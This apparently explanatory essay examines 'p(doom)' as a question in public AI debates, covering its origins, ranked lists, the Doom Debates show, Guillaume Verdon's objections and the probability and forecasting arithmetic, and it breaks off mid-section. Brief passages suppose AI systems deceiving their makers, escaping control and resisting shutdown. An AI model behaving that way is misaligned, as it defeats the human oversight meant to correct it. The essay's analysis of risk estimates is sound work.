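# "What is your p(doom)?" as a question in public debates about AI

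## What does the question ask, and how did it become standard?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe for humanity. The notation comes from mathematics, where p(X) stands for the probability of X. Since 2023 interviewers have asked AI researchers, company heads, politicians and internet personalities "What's your p(doom)?", and people who work in AI ask one another at parties. The expected answer is a percentage. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reasonably described the term to general readers as shorthand for "a best guess".

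The probability is subjective, a number for how strongly a person believes something. There are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity from which to calculate it. AISafety.info, in *What is "p(doom)"?*, compares the figure to a hunch about a sports match. A spectator who gives team A a 20% chance of winning might bet against it at 4 to 1, even with no past matches between the two teams to go on. The same person may give a different number next month because something else is on their mind, without having learned anything new. Giving a figure also doesn't imply that catastrophe is inevitable, although "doom" sounds like fate. A person who says 20% thinks humanity is four times as likely to escape as not.

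In its strict sense, "doom" means an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a catastrophe existential only if humanity could never recover from it. They class the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would be existential on their definition, even if billions of people lived under it. Many speakers use the word more loosely. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, kept by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, also counts a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, or social collapse after a cyberattack. Two people who both say 20% may therefore be forecasting different events.

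Most of the public argument over p(doom) is between accelerationists and safety advocates. Accelerationists want AI to be developed faster. Their best-known movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), began online in the summer of 2022 with the posts of "Beff Jezos", a pseudonym of the engineer Guillaume Verdon. Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, found a loose network with plenty of memes and hardly any organisation. Some of its supporters just want less regulation, while others believe that, under the laws of physics, intelligence is meant to spread and consume ever more energy. The investor Marc Andreessen, its most prominent admirer, has said that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Safety advocates believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the world needs precautions, but they disagree about which ones.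 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, backed by military force. Accelerationists call safety advocates "doomers", and some safety advocates have adopted the name. The philosopher Émile Torres, who belongs to neither camp, told Dodds that the conflict was "a family dispute" that leaves out present harms such as algorithmic bias.

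### From a comment thread to the newspapers

The earliest known use of the term is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted in May 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum of the rationalist community. Rationalists try to use probability theory to reason better, and many of them worried about AI long before the industry did. Tyler was soon using the term to make fun of the people who now answer the question most readily. In a 2010 comment, he advised anyone interested in "p(DOOM)" against consulting "a DOOM-mongering organisation, that wants your dollars", by which he meant Yudkowsky's institute. Other users voted the comment down.

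After that, there are few written records of the term until late 2021, when the safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion with members of the same institute. Those who have since told its history agree that it was a joke. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* places the joke in rationalist circles at the end of the 2000s, and Levin's *The doom scale* traces it to forums of AI researchers and philosophers. The humour presumably came from applying textbook notation to the end of the world.

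The question reached a wider public in 2023. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March. In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google and began to warn about the technology. In July Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told Australia's ABC News that his estimate was about 20%. ABC's headline described the question as something that had "started as a dark in-joke". By then Fast Company had already told readers how to work out their own score. On 6 December 2023, *The New York Times* published Kevin Roose's article "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric", and other outlets picked it up at once. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023), published a day later, described the term as a way "to signal your opinion" and said that a high figure makes you a doomer. The writer gave a personal p(doom) of "maybe 0.05", but the article had just described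 the scale as running to 100, so the figure could mean either 5% or 0.05%.

The question became small talk in the AI industry. Levin, an executive at a San Francisco AI startup, has heard it many times at parties as an opening line, much as others mention the weather. The wider public came to it later. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people discovered in September 2026 that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction.

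### The public lists

After well-known people started giving figures, others began collecting them. PauseAI ranks named individuals from the highest number to the lowest, links each percentage to its source, and includes some physical dangers for comparison. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is at the top, followed by Yudkowsky. Ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette rank below them, with a risk of about 84% if the player spins the cylinder each time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is directly above a single pull, which has a risk of about 17%. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has the lowest figure of anyone on the list, just above the yearly risk of a shark attack. He thinks an asteroid is more likely than AI to wipe out humanity.

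PauseAI warns that the people on its list define doom differently and often give no time horizon, which makes their numbers hard to compare, but it compares them anyway. It ends by asking readers to join the group "however high" their own number is. This is effective campaign material, partly because comparing a 17% chance to Russian roulette makes it seem less abstract than listing it beside other percentages.

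Wikipedia's article on the term has a plainer table. In late 2026 it listed about forty names in alphabetical order, many with a date and a footnote on exactly what the person had said. The figures run from 0% for Andreessen to an upper bound of 99.999999% for Yampolskiy. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are both listed as "greater than 0%", which rules out only zero. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* instead sorts people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work, and flags anyone who builds or funds AI systems.

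These lists probably help to keep the question going. New answers can be added to them, and people can compare their own numbers with those already listed. At the party that Levin describes, a product manager named Diana gives her own number (35) and then recites Elon Musk's, Amodei's and Yudkowsky's from memory. Four of the entries on Wikipedia cite the same online show, *Doom Debates*.

### How the exchange goes

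Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur and investor, started *Doom Debates* to argue about AI risk with anyone who would come on. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, he describes the show as "one big debate" on the p(doom) question. His guests have included Yudkowsky, the AI critic Gary Marcus, and current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Shapira puts his own p(doom) at 50%.

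After asking for the number, Shapira takes the guest through what he calls the Doom Train. Each stop is a reason for thinking that all will be well, for example that a machine much cleverer than people would also be morally better than they are. A guest who finds a reason convincing gets off there, and a guest who rejects every one rides to the end. Some of the audience have taken the device further. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts a probability on each of eleven such claims. The writer's first attempt gave about 37.5%, which seemed far too high, so the writer discounted it for various biases and arrived at 3.38%. The writer reached the figure in the title a year later.

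The conversation tends to follow the same order on the show and off it. One person asks for the number, and the other asks what it covers. The second person then gives a figure or declines to, and a challenge follows either way.

People who decline to answer are usually asked again. When the people at the party repeated the question, Levin felt she had to answer. She wondered whether "the end" meant the end of humanity, mass unemployment or an economic crisis, and then said maybe twenty. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist. According to AISafety.info, the interviewer asked whether that meant 0%, and Khan replied that it was more like 15%. The exchange is a good argument for asking the question, because most listeners would not have taken "I'm an optimist" to mean 15%.

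A person who does give a number has to defend it. Isaac King, who had argued the point at length on Twitter, writes in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that accelerationists usually reply that the figure is made up and meaningless. Safety advocates ask why it is so low.

Nearly all of this appears in the first few minutes of Shapira's February 2026 debate with the political streamer Steven Bonnell, known as Destiny. Destiny has millions of followers and, by his own account, had not read deeply about AI risk. The published version, *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, has a chapter titled "What's Your P(Doom)?" followed by a trademark sign. Shapira announces the biggest question of the show and tells Destiny that a wild guess will do, even one off by a factor of ten. A jingle plays whose only words are "P(Doom)" and "What's your P(Doom)?", and then Shapira repeats the question himself.

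Destiny responds by asking whether doom means general AI destroying the whole planet. Shapira says that doom is "a variable definition", roughly the permanent end of humanity's future. Destiny then asks what period the question covers and whether it concerns AI alone, and Shapira leaves both up to him. Destiny puts the chance that no humans at all remain, from AI or any other cause, below 1% over the next hundred years, and the chance of an event that kills most of humanity under 5%. About twenty minutes later, after Destiny concedes that an AI could in principle overpower people, Shapira asks why he won't give it even one percent. Destiny says that he is "vibing it", because he has not yet seen anything that looks like a threat to humanity. By the end he has gone up to 5%, this time for AI alone and over twenty years.

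Shapira asked good questions, and they deserved better answers than they got. His show is built around a single number, yet he cared surprisingly little which number he got. This is partly because the opening figure mainly serves to get the guest talking. He did specify the cause and the period the last time he asked.

### Is the number a badge?

It makes sense to call the exchange a ritual. The wording is fixed, so people say "What's your p(doom)?" even where "How worried are you about AI?" would do, and on *Doom Debates* they say it to music. The question also has a fixed place in the conversation, at the start of a chat in San Francisco and at the start and end of Shapira's interview. Listeners take the answer as a sign of which side the speaker is on. When Destiny reached 5%, Shapira cheered and told him he had made it to the lower edge of the "sane zone", which runs from 5% to 95%.

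King goes further, arguing that stating a p(doom) is now in large part a sign of group membership. He calls the term a shibboleth, a word that shows who belongs, for the subculture of people worried about existential risk. He writes that they celebrate when somebody powerful uses it, and that some of them state a high figure to fit in, which makes it harder to find out what anyone believes. Outsiders, he adds, can then group them together as "doomers" and dismiss them all when one argues badly. King makes this criticism as someone worried about AI himself, but his evidence is thin. He labels the post as speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. The closest it comes to documenting social pressure is a joke he once saw there and couldn't find again, about people losing their place in the effective altruists' "cuddle pile" because their p(doom) was too low.

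*In partial defence of p(doom)*, an essay by a safety advocate whose own figure is around 80%, suggests a practical reply to King. The advocate describes asking the question of people who build AI at the leading companies. If someone answers below 1%, the conversation should start with the basic arguments for worry. If they answer 80%, the two can skip those arguments and discuss what someone in that job ought to do. Either answer leads to the question "why?", which a mere badge would not. But the advocate also supposes that anyone below 1% is probably ignorant of the arguments or "maybe dumb in some ways", so this use of the question still sorts people into insiders and outsiders to a fair extent.

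The figures are a bigger problem for King's view, because they match the camps so poorly. Wikipedia lists the philosopher Toby Ord at 10% and Yudkowsky at above 95%, and both are among the people most associated with the subculture. If members gave a number mainly to show that they belonged, their numbers would probably be closer together, though any double-digit figure may be enough to show it. High numbers are also common among people who are building the technology as fast as they can. Axios quotes Amodei at 25% and Musk at up to 20%, and both run companies that develop advanced AI. Kevin, the researcher who asked Levin the question, works at one of the big AI companies and puts his own number at around 60%. He had just bought a Tesla, which made Diana wonder whether he believed that number.

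Refusing to give a p(doom) also doesn't show that someone is an accelerationist. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attach a note to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* in which they object to assigning a p(doom) at all. PauseAI and Wikipedia still list a figure for Yudkowsky.

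## Why did the founder of effective accelerationism refuse to give a number?

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, also objects to the number, and no accelerationist has explained the objection more fully. He appeared on the AI researcher Lex Fridman's podcast in December 2023, the month Forbes revealed that he was Jezos. Fridman asked him how likely AI was to eventually kill all or most humans. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon replies that he is "not a fan of that calculation", which he finds sloppy, and a little later says, "I don't have a p(doom)". Verdon used to work on quantum computing at Google and now runs Extropic, a company that designs chips for AI. He gives four reasons for his objection, mostly in the language of physics, but they are easier to assess than they sound.

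### Adding up every future

Verdon starts with what a proper estimate would require. One would model the world as a Markov process, a system that moves from one state to the next with odds that depend only on where it is now. (In a hidden Markov process, which he also mentions, an observer sees only indirect signs of the state.) One would then carry out a "stochastic path integral", a calculation that takes every path the world could follow and weights each by its probability. P(doom) would be the total weight of the paths that end in catastrophe:

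P(doom) = sum of P(path) over all paths that end in doom

The number of paths is so large that nobody can do this, and people give a figure anyway.

This definition is fine, but it is far too strict as a condition for giving a probability, because nobody meets it for anything. A football match can unfold in more ways than anyone could list, and bookmakers still set odds on it by treating huge groups of those ways as one event. Pollsters estimate how a country will vote from a thousand interviews.

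Verdon has a point when he complains that doomers don't normalise, meaning that they count the futures that go wrong without weighing them against all the others. Somebody who has spent years thinking up ways for AI to kill people will have a long list, but the list isn't a fair sample of possible futures, and its length is little evidence of how likely any item on it is. That is a good reason to distrust a figure that came from brainstorming disasters.

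### Frightened brains

Verdon thinks evolution has made fair sampling very hard for people. Our ancestors lost only a few seconds when they mistook a shadow for a predator, but died if they failed to recognize a real one, so people tend to imagine threats. He adds that people high in neuroticism, who are prone to worry, think about disaster all day and then claim that their sampling is unbiased.

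Some of this is probably true, but if fear inflates a p(doom), that is a reason to lower the estimate rather than refuse to give one. Someone whose bathroom scale reads three kilos heavy can subtract three kilos. Anyone who calls an estimate too high must have some idea of what a better one would be. Verdon doesn't say how large the bias is, so a listener can't tell whether a frightened person's 20% should become 15% or 0.1%.

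If neuroticism disqualifies the doomers' numbers, optimism should also disqualify the reassurances of AI founders. In a 2026 interview on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon says that he had to be a "slightly insane optimist" to start Extropic. People who found AI companies are surely more hopeful about AI than the average person, and they have money at stake. Extropic had about $14 million in seed funding by the time Reason published *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

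Fridman grants that people fear everything that can kill them, but replies that they can still reason about which things are deadly. Verdon partly concedes this a few minutes later, when he calls the habit of treating the unknown as dangerous "a good heuristic for survival".

### Chaos

The argument from chaos is the most technical of the four and the most interesting. Two copies of a chaotic system that start out almost identical soon behave quite differently. If the gap between them at the start is d, the gap after time t is roughly

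gap(t) ≈ d × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the copies separate. Suppose the gap doubles every day. After ten days it is about a thousand times as large, and after twenty days a million times. Measuring the starting state twice as accurately buys only one more day of useful forecasting. Verdon concludes that nobody can predict the future in much detail, and he asks for some humility about it.

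Chaos rules out precise long-range prediction, but people can still estimate probabilities, and chaos is one of the main reasons they do. Weather is chaotic, so forecasters run their models dozens of times from slightly different starting points. If it rains in 30% of the runs, they can give a 30% chance of rain. This method can't forecast a particular day months ahead, but everyone still knows that January in Montreal will be colder than July. Similarly, a roulette ball is so sensitive to the croupier's hand that nobody at the table can predict the next number, but the casino still knows the odds.

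Verdon has a better example than the weather. While at Google, he was present for simulations connected with its "quantum supremacy" experiment, in which a quantum chip performed a task the company judged out of reach for ordinary supercomputers. He says even the biggest supercomputer can't estimate the probabilities of certain outcomes in a system like that. So the difficulty of prediction would extend to probabilities as well as outcomes.

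Verdon is right about individual outcomes. Each run of the 2019 experiment produced one string of 53 ones and zeros, out of about nine quadrillion possible strings, and the exact probability of a particular string was hard to work out. But a question about a large group of strings can be easy, such as the chance that the first digit is a one, which is close to a half. P(doom) is also about a large group, all the histories in which most people die, and it has only two possible answers. He says we can't predict the future "with that much granularity", but asking whether humanity survives requires very little.

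The probability of an AI catastrophe can't be worked out from symmetry, as it can for a roulette wheel, or from a long record of comparable cases, as it can for the weather. Any estimate should therefore be tentative, and its decimal places deserve little confidence. But if the future is too chaotic for anyone to call a catastrophe likely, it is also too chaotic for anyone to call one unlikely, and Verdon plainly thinks one is unlikely.

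### Why aren't the doomers rich?

Verdon finishes with a jibe. If people could forecast this well, he says, they would be very rich from trading on the stock market.

That line would work against someone who claimed to know the year AI will take over, but a person who says 20% is claiming much less. Traders make money by predicting prices more accurately than other traders, over a period short enough for them to spend the winnings. A bet on human extinction can't make money this way, because nobody would be left to collect. Someone who foresaw the growth of AI could have profited from chipmakers' shares, but accelerationists expected that growth too, so the profit wouldn't show who was right about the danger.

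The stock market is an odd example for him to choose, because many professionals estimate probabilities for it even though it is very unpredictable. For instance, the price of a share option depends on how likely the share is to pass a given level.

### The forecasts he does make

Almost immediately after appealing to chaos, Verdon makes a forecast. He says the only prior anyone has is the laws of physics, and that those laws favour growth. In Bayesian inference, a prior is the probability a person starts with before looking at the evidence, which then moves it up or down. Verdon bases his prior on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. He holds that arrangements of matter that are better at capturing energy and giving off heat are exponentially more likely, and he applies this to civilisations as well as molecules. Earlier in the interview, he says that physics makes the future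 "better and grander statistically". He also expects AI to advance along a single exponential with no sudden takeoff, and thinks the most likely future is one in which people augment themselves with AI.

These forecasts are about the same chaotic world. Verdon could reasonably defend them as broad trends that can be predicted even when the details can't. A marble dropped into a bowl takes an unpredictable path but still ends up at the bottom. But many safety advocates reason the same way when they argue that a much more intelligent system would end up in control, whatever route it took. Verdon can dispute their reasons for expecting that outcome, but he can't rule out this kind of argument just because the world is chaotic.

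The growth forecast doesn't answer Fridman's question either, since machines that had replaced people might capture a great deal of energy. Fridman raises this possibility by citing Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who argues that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Verdon replies that people only run the AIs that are useful to them, so the market will tame AI much as people turned wolves into dogs. He may be right, but this is a claim about economics, which he can't derive from thermodynamics.

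Verdon's clearest inconsistency comes a few minutes after the refusal, when Fridman suggests estimating p(doom) in a more "philosophical" sense, from history and human nature, and Verdon more or less does so. He says one of the biggest existential risks is that a few companies and the government end up controlling all the AI. Because history shows how badly people behave with that much power, he says, this has a much higher likelihood "in my Bayesian inference" than scenarios whose prior comes from the *Terminator* films.

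That comparison implies more than he admits. If "much higher" means at least ten times as likely, the chance of an AI takeover can't exceed 10%, because no probability can exceed 100%. And if he thought a takeover had a 1% chance, he would have to give concentrated control at least 10%. If doom includes permanent tyranny, his p(doom) might be rather high. Fridman had asked about the death of most humans, so Verdon can decline that question and still worry about tyranny. But he can't consistently rank two probabilities while holding that the system is too chaotic for either to mean anything.

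### Ten steps at 80%

Verdon also challenges doomers to trace the chain of events that would lead to doom and to give him a good probability for each link. Very often, he says, one of the links is physically impossible or highly unlikely. The request is useful, although it is strange coming from someone who has just said that nobody can estimate such things.

The probability that every step in a chain happens is a product:

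P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × ...

If a story depends on ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. So a story can be improbable even when every step sounds probable. People easily miss this because each extra detail makes the story more vivid.

Anyone who wants a low answer can abuse the method by adding stages. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes this criticism and notes that Yudkowsky called the mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". Five stages at 90% each multiply to 59%, and five at 80% multiply to about one in three. The blogger accepts that enough stages, with false modesty about each, can make almost any event look improbable, but replies that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.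 Both mistakes are common, so it matters how the stages relate to each other.

The conditions after the word "given" in the formula are easy to neglect. If an AI has already deceived its makers and escaped their control, it is probably very capable and their safeguards are probably weak, so the next step is likelier than it seemed at the start. The effect can be large. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile, with each of ten steps having a 99% chance, or robust, with each having a 61% chance. Seen from the start, each step still has an 80% chance, but the chance of all ten is about 46%, because in a fragile world all of them happen about 90% of the time.

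A single chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. If there were five unrelated routes, each with an 11% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 43%. Real routes would overlap, so the true total would be lower, though still above 11%. The same arithmetic applies to good futures. Verdon hopes that AI will help to master fusion, lengthen lives and settle Mars, while power over it stays widely spread, and the probability of all of this also shrinks quickly at 80% a step.

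### One estimate, step by step

Liam Robins, who wrote *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, has done roughly what Verdon asks for. Robins was a mathematics student when he first published an estimate in 2025. It came to 2.76%, and he soon revised it to 3.38%. He then went through his figures on the Doom Train, as Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* records. They included these:

| Reason for thinking that all will be well | Robins's probability |
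|---|---|
| AI that matches people at all mental work isn't coming soon | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% |
| People would stop a dangerous AI in time | 20% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% |
| People can align a superintelligence with their wishes | 20% |
| Peace follows once they have done so | 80% |
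| A hostile superintelligence would spare people | 1% |

Robins's total of about 37.5% is much better calculated than the roughly 5.5% that comes from simply multiplying together the chances that each of the nine reasons fails. Multiplying all nine assumes that people fail to align the AI and also that peace breaks down after they have succeeded, which can't both happen in the same future.

The chances cover two separate routes to a bad outcome. On the first, a hostile AI arrives and nobody aligns it or stops it. Multiplying the eight chances other than the one for peace gives about 28%. On the second, the AI is harmless, either by nature or because people aligned it, but the world still goes wrong. This adds just under ten percentage points if the 20% chance of no peace applies to every harmless AI. The total is about 37%, very close to the figure Robins reported.

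The next stage is weaker because Robins multiplied a probability by "Bayes factors", which should multiply odds. Bayes factors are multipliers for how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and he used three to make his discount. The first was for all the past predictions of doom that failed, the second for the low estimates of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), and the third for the apparent calm of AI insiders and governments. His result, 3.38%, is 9% of 37.5%, so he multiplied the probability by 0.09. But a probability of 37.5% means odds of 0.6 to 1, and multiplying those by 0.09 gives 0.054 to 1, or a probability of about 5.1%. The mistake, which is also in the 2.76% version, made the later figure about a third lower than Robins's own assumptions implied.

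The three reductions also overlap. Superforecasters presumably know that earlier predictions of doom were wrong, so a discount for their opinion already includes part of the discount for history. This is the problem of correlated steps again, except that here it lowers the answer.

Robins had cut his probability that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15% after reading one Anthropic paper, and by the end of the show he had revised the Bayes factors and moved to 8%. Shapira warns in the same conversation that the stops aren't independent events, so nobody can rigorously multiply their probabilities. He suspects a realistic version would have 11,000 stops.

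Verdon could fairly call all this sloppy, but Robins wrote down his steps, so other people can find the mistake and correct it, which changes the answer from 3.4% to 5.1%. They can't do this for someone who thinks the danger is small but declines to give a number.

### The posts, and a later interview

Accelerationists are ruder online than Verdon was with Fridman. They call their opponents "decels", short for deceleration, as well as "doomers". Reason quotes a post, ending "We are not the same", in which Jezos mocks people who claim to be building "an artificial god in the human image" and says e/acc is building a conduit for the "thermodynamic god" that created us all.

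The best evidence that accelerationists mock the number itself comes from an opponent, Isaac King. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, he reports that attempts to explain probability theory to accelerationists often end with them denying that probabilities are valid at all, which he calls "motivated innumeracy". If his account is fair, these accelerationists hold a cruder view than Verdon, who readily talks about priors and Bayesian inference.

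Verdon has since explained on Manifold why he posts as he does. He says social media algorithms push every debate towards two extremes, so he invented a character to take the position opposite to the prevailing one, even if his real opinions might lie somewhere in between. A careful post takes a long time and few people read it, whereas he can send out a hundred short ones in a day. He saw the debate as a war for space in people's minds, because policy follows opinion. His account suggests that the long interviews are a better guide to what he believes.

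The *Manifold* interview took place at a conference in Berkeley full of the people he opposes. Nobody asks for his p(doom), and he doesn't volunteer one. He still argues from temperament. When Hsu asks what he says to a worried doomer at a party, he jokes that he first asks whether they have an anxiety disorder. But his main argument is now "hyperstition", the idea that believing in an outcome helps to bring it about. He had mentioned this to Fridman too, but here he applies it directly to doomers, telling them that doom would be much less likely if they stopped thinking about it. His example is research on dangerous viruses, which can end in a laboratory leak.

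Hyperstition is a different reason for avoiding the question, since it would apply even to a perfectly accurate p(doom). It does happen, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes it fail. But fear can also prevent what people fear. Engineers who expected computers to break down at the start of 2000 repaired them beforehand. The phrase "much less likely" is also another comparison between two probabilities.

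Verdon still calls the laws of physics the only fundamental priors. He sounds surer about concentrated power than he did in 2023. He says he can "pretty much guarantee" that self-interested people will capture AI if the world over-centralises it. This amounts to a conditional probability close to 100%, since it assumes that over-centralisation happens. He tells Hsu that he would rather die than see the AI-run tyranny he has in mind.

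Verdon says that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important, perhaps with some regulation of AI, though not of any kind proposed so far. For now he wants none. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* recounts a similar position in his earlier debate with the safety advocate Connor Leahy, where he agreed that policy work should happen but thought it "far too early". He also tells Hsu, again without giving a probability, that humans and machines could end up at war. If AIs came to care about their own survival, he says, a movement that wanted to unplug them and bomb the data centres would turn them into enemies.

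## Is it unscientific to put a probability on AI catastrophe?

Verdon objected to p(doom) because he thinks the world is too chaotic to forecast. A more common complaint is that the number is unscientific because nobody can check it. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen asked the people who expect AI to kill everyone, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He wrote that their only answer was that nobody can prove it won't happen. The press made a similar point in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. Axios wrote that there was no scientific way to determine the odds, and Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data supported the figure.

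Andreessen's questions come from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be one that an observation could refute. A black swan, for example, would refute "all swans are white". Neither a catastrophe nor its absence would refute "there is a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2035", but the same is true of rain and "there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow", and meteorology is a science. A single outcome can refute a probability only if it is 0% or 100%, so a catastrophe would refute Andreessen's own estimate of 0%.

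His best question was how anyone would know that we were getting into a danger zone. If a safety advocate expects AI systems to resist being switched off long before they could overpower anyone, the advocate can say so in advance and others can look for it. Their findings would test the reasoning behind the advocate's probability, though they wouldn't confirm a particular percentage. An advocate who expects no warning can give him a much less useful answer.

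### No past cases and no trusted model

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make a more careful version of the charge in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, but argue that nobody has given governments a good reason to trust any particular estimate of the risk from AI. Like accelerationists, they oppose restricting AI development. But they don't ask anyone to build AI faster, and they want policies that would do some good whether the risk turned out to be large or negligible.

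Most estimates of risk rest on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice of reference class matters more in politics. When people began to ask whether Greece would leave the eurozone, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who did most to make forecasting a field of research, points out that a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit to past failed negotiations or treaty withdrawals. For AI catastrophe, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

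A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases, and can extend that relationship to the large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The probability of an AI catastrophe also depends on technical progress and governments' reactions to it, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

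That leaves judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds about, among other things, the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their final estimates were still far apart:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
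|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons the participants gave, and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer over dinner. One worry was that AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone. They see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think adding a percentage makes it more reliable.

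### Scoring a forecaster

Tetlock became interested in forecasting in the 1980s, when he noticed how deeply eminent analysts disagreed about the cold war. The economist Tim Harford (2026) says in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this disagreement made it hard to see what the word "expert" could mean. Tetlock responded by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting to see whether the forecast was right.

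A few hundred forecasts can show whether a forecaster is any good, though a single forecast of 30% can't. If the events she gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time, she is well calibrated. The events can be unrelated, so forecasts about elections and storms can be counted together.

Calibration alone is too easy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anybody with an umbrella. Forecasting contests therefore use scores that also reward people for departing from the average when they have good reason to. The best known is the Brier score:

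Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. The person who always says 30% scores 0.21. Someone who says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one scores 0.01.

Extinction defeats this method, since nobody would be around to do the scoring. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, remarks that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" here. Waiting doesn't help much if humanity survives, either. Suppose an optimist gives a 0.1% chance of extinction within ten years and a pessimist gives 10%. Ten years later everyone is still alive. The optimist had given that outcome a probability of 99.9%, and the pessimist 90%, so survival favours the optimist by

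0.999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1 to 1

Someone who had found the two figures equally believable should now favour the optimist's figure by 53% to 47%. If both people repeated their forecasts every decade, humanity would have to survive for about 220 years before the evidence favoured the optimist by 10 to 1. With ordinary forecasts, evidence builds up much faster. If they had given the same two figures to each of a hundred unrelated events, and none had happened, the evidence would favour the optimist by more than 30,000 to 1.

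Nobody can score the extinction forecast itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is not an adequate substitute, because even a long one couldn't expose a person who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good except that the rival never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster had the better Brier score. With another common score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, it would take about a hundred million.

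This is too pessimistic, because they assume that the two people forecast different events, so luck in the events hides a small difference in skill. In most contests everyone answers the same questions, and most of that luck cancels out. With their other assumptions unchanged, roughly a hundred thousand shared questions would be enough under either scoring rule. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough, and an institute could collect that many over time.

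Their other example, which is harder to answer, is someone with a superb record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this forecast, because being good at predicting elections doesn't show that someone can predict alien landings. AI extinction may be nearly as far from anything forecasters have practised on.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found that the superforecasters and the subject experts had done about equally well. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that, if they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters' low figures more, because earlier research found that experts forecast worse. The new scores give little support to that preference.

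In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions about AI progress with eighteen months of results. The superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Narayanan and Kapoor should welcome this kind of evidence, since they support forecasts of AI milestones, which can be checked against results. This doesn't show that the superforecasters also underestimate the danger, but some of them may have given low figures for extinction because they expected AI to develop slowly.

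### Why give a number at all?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many rationalist readers, wrote the best-known defence of such figures. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in a long series of trials, such as draws from an urn. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) argues that people should also use probabilities for one-off events.

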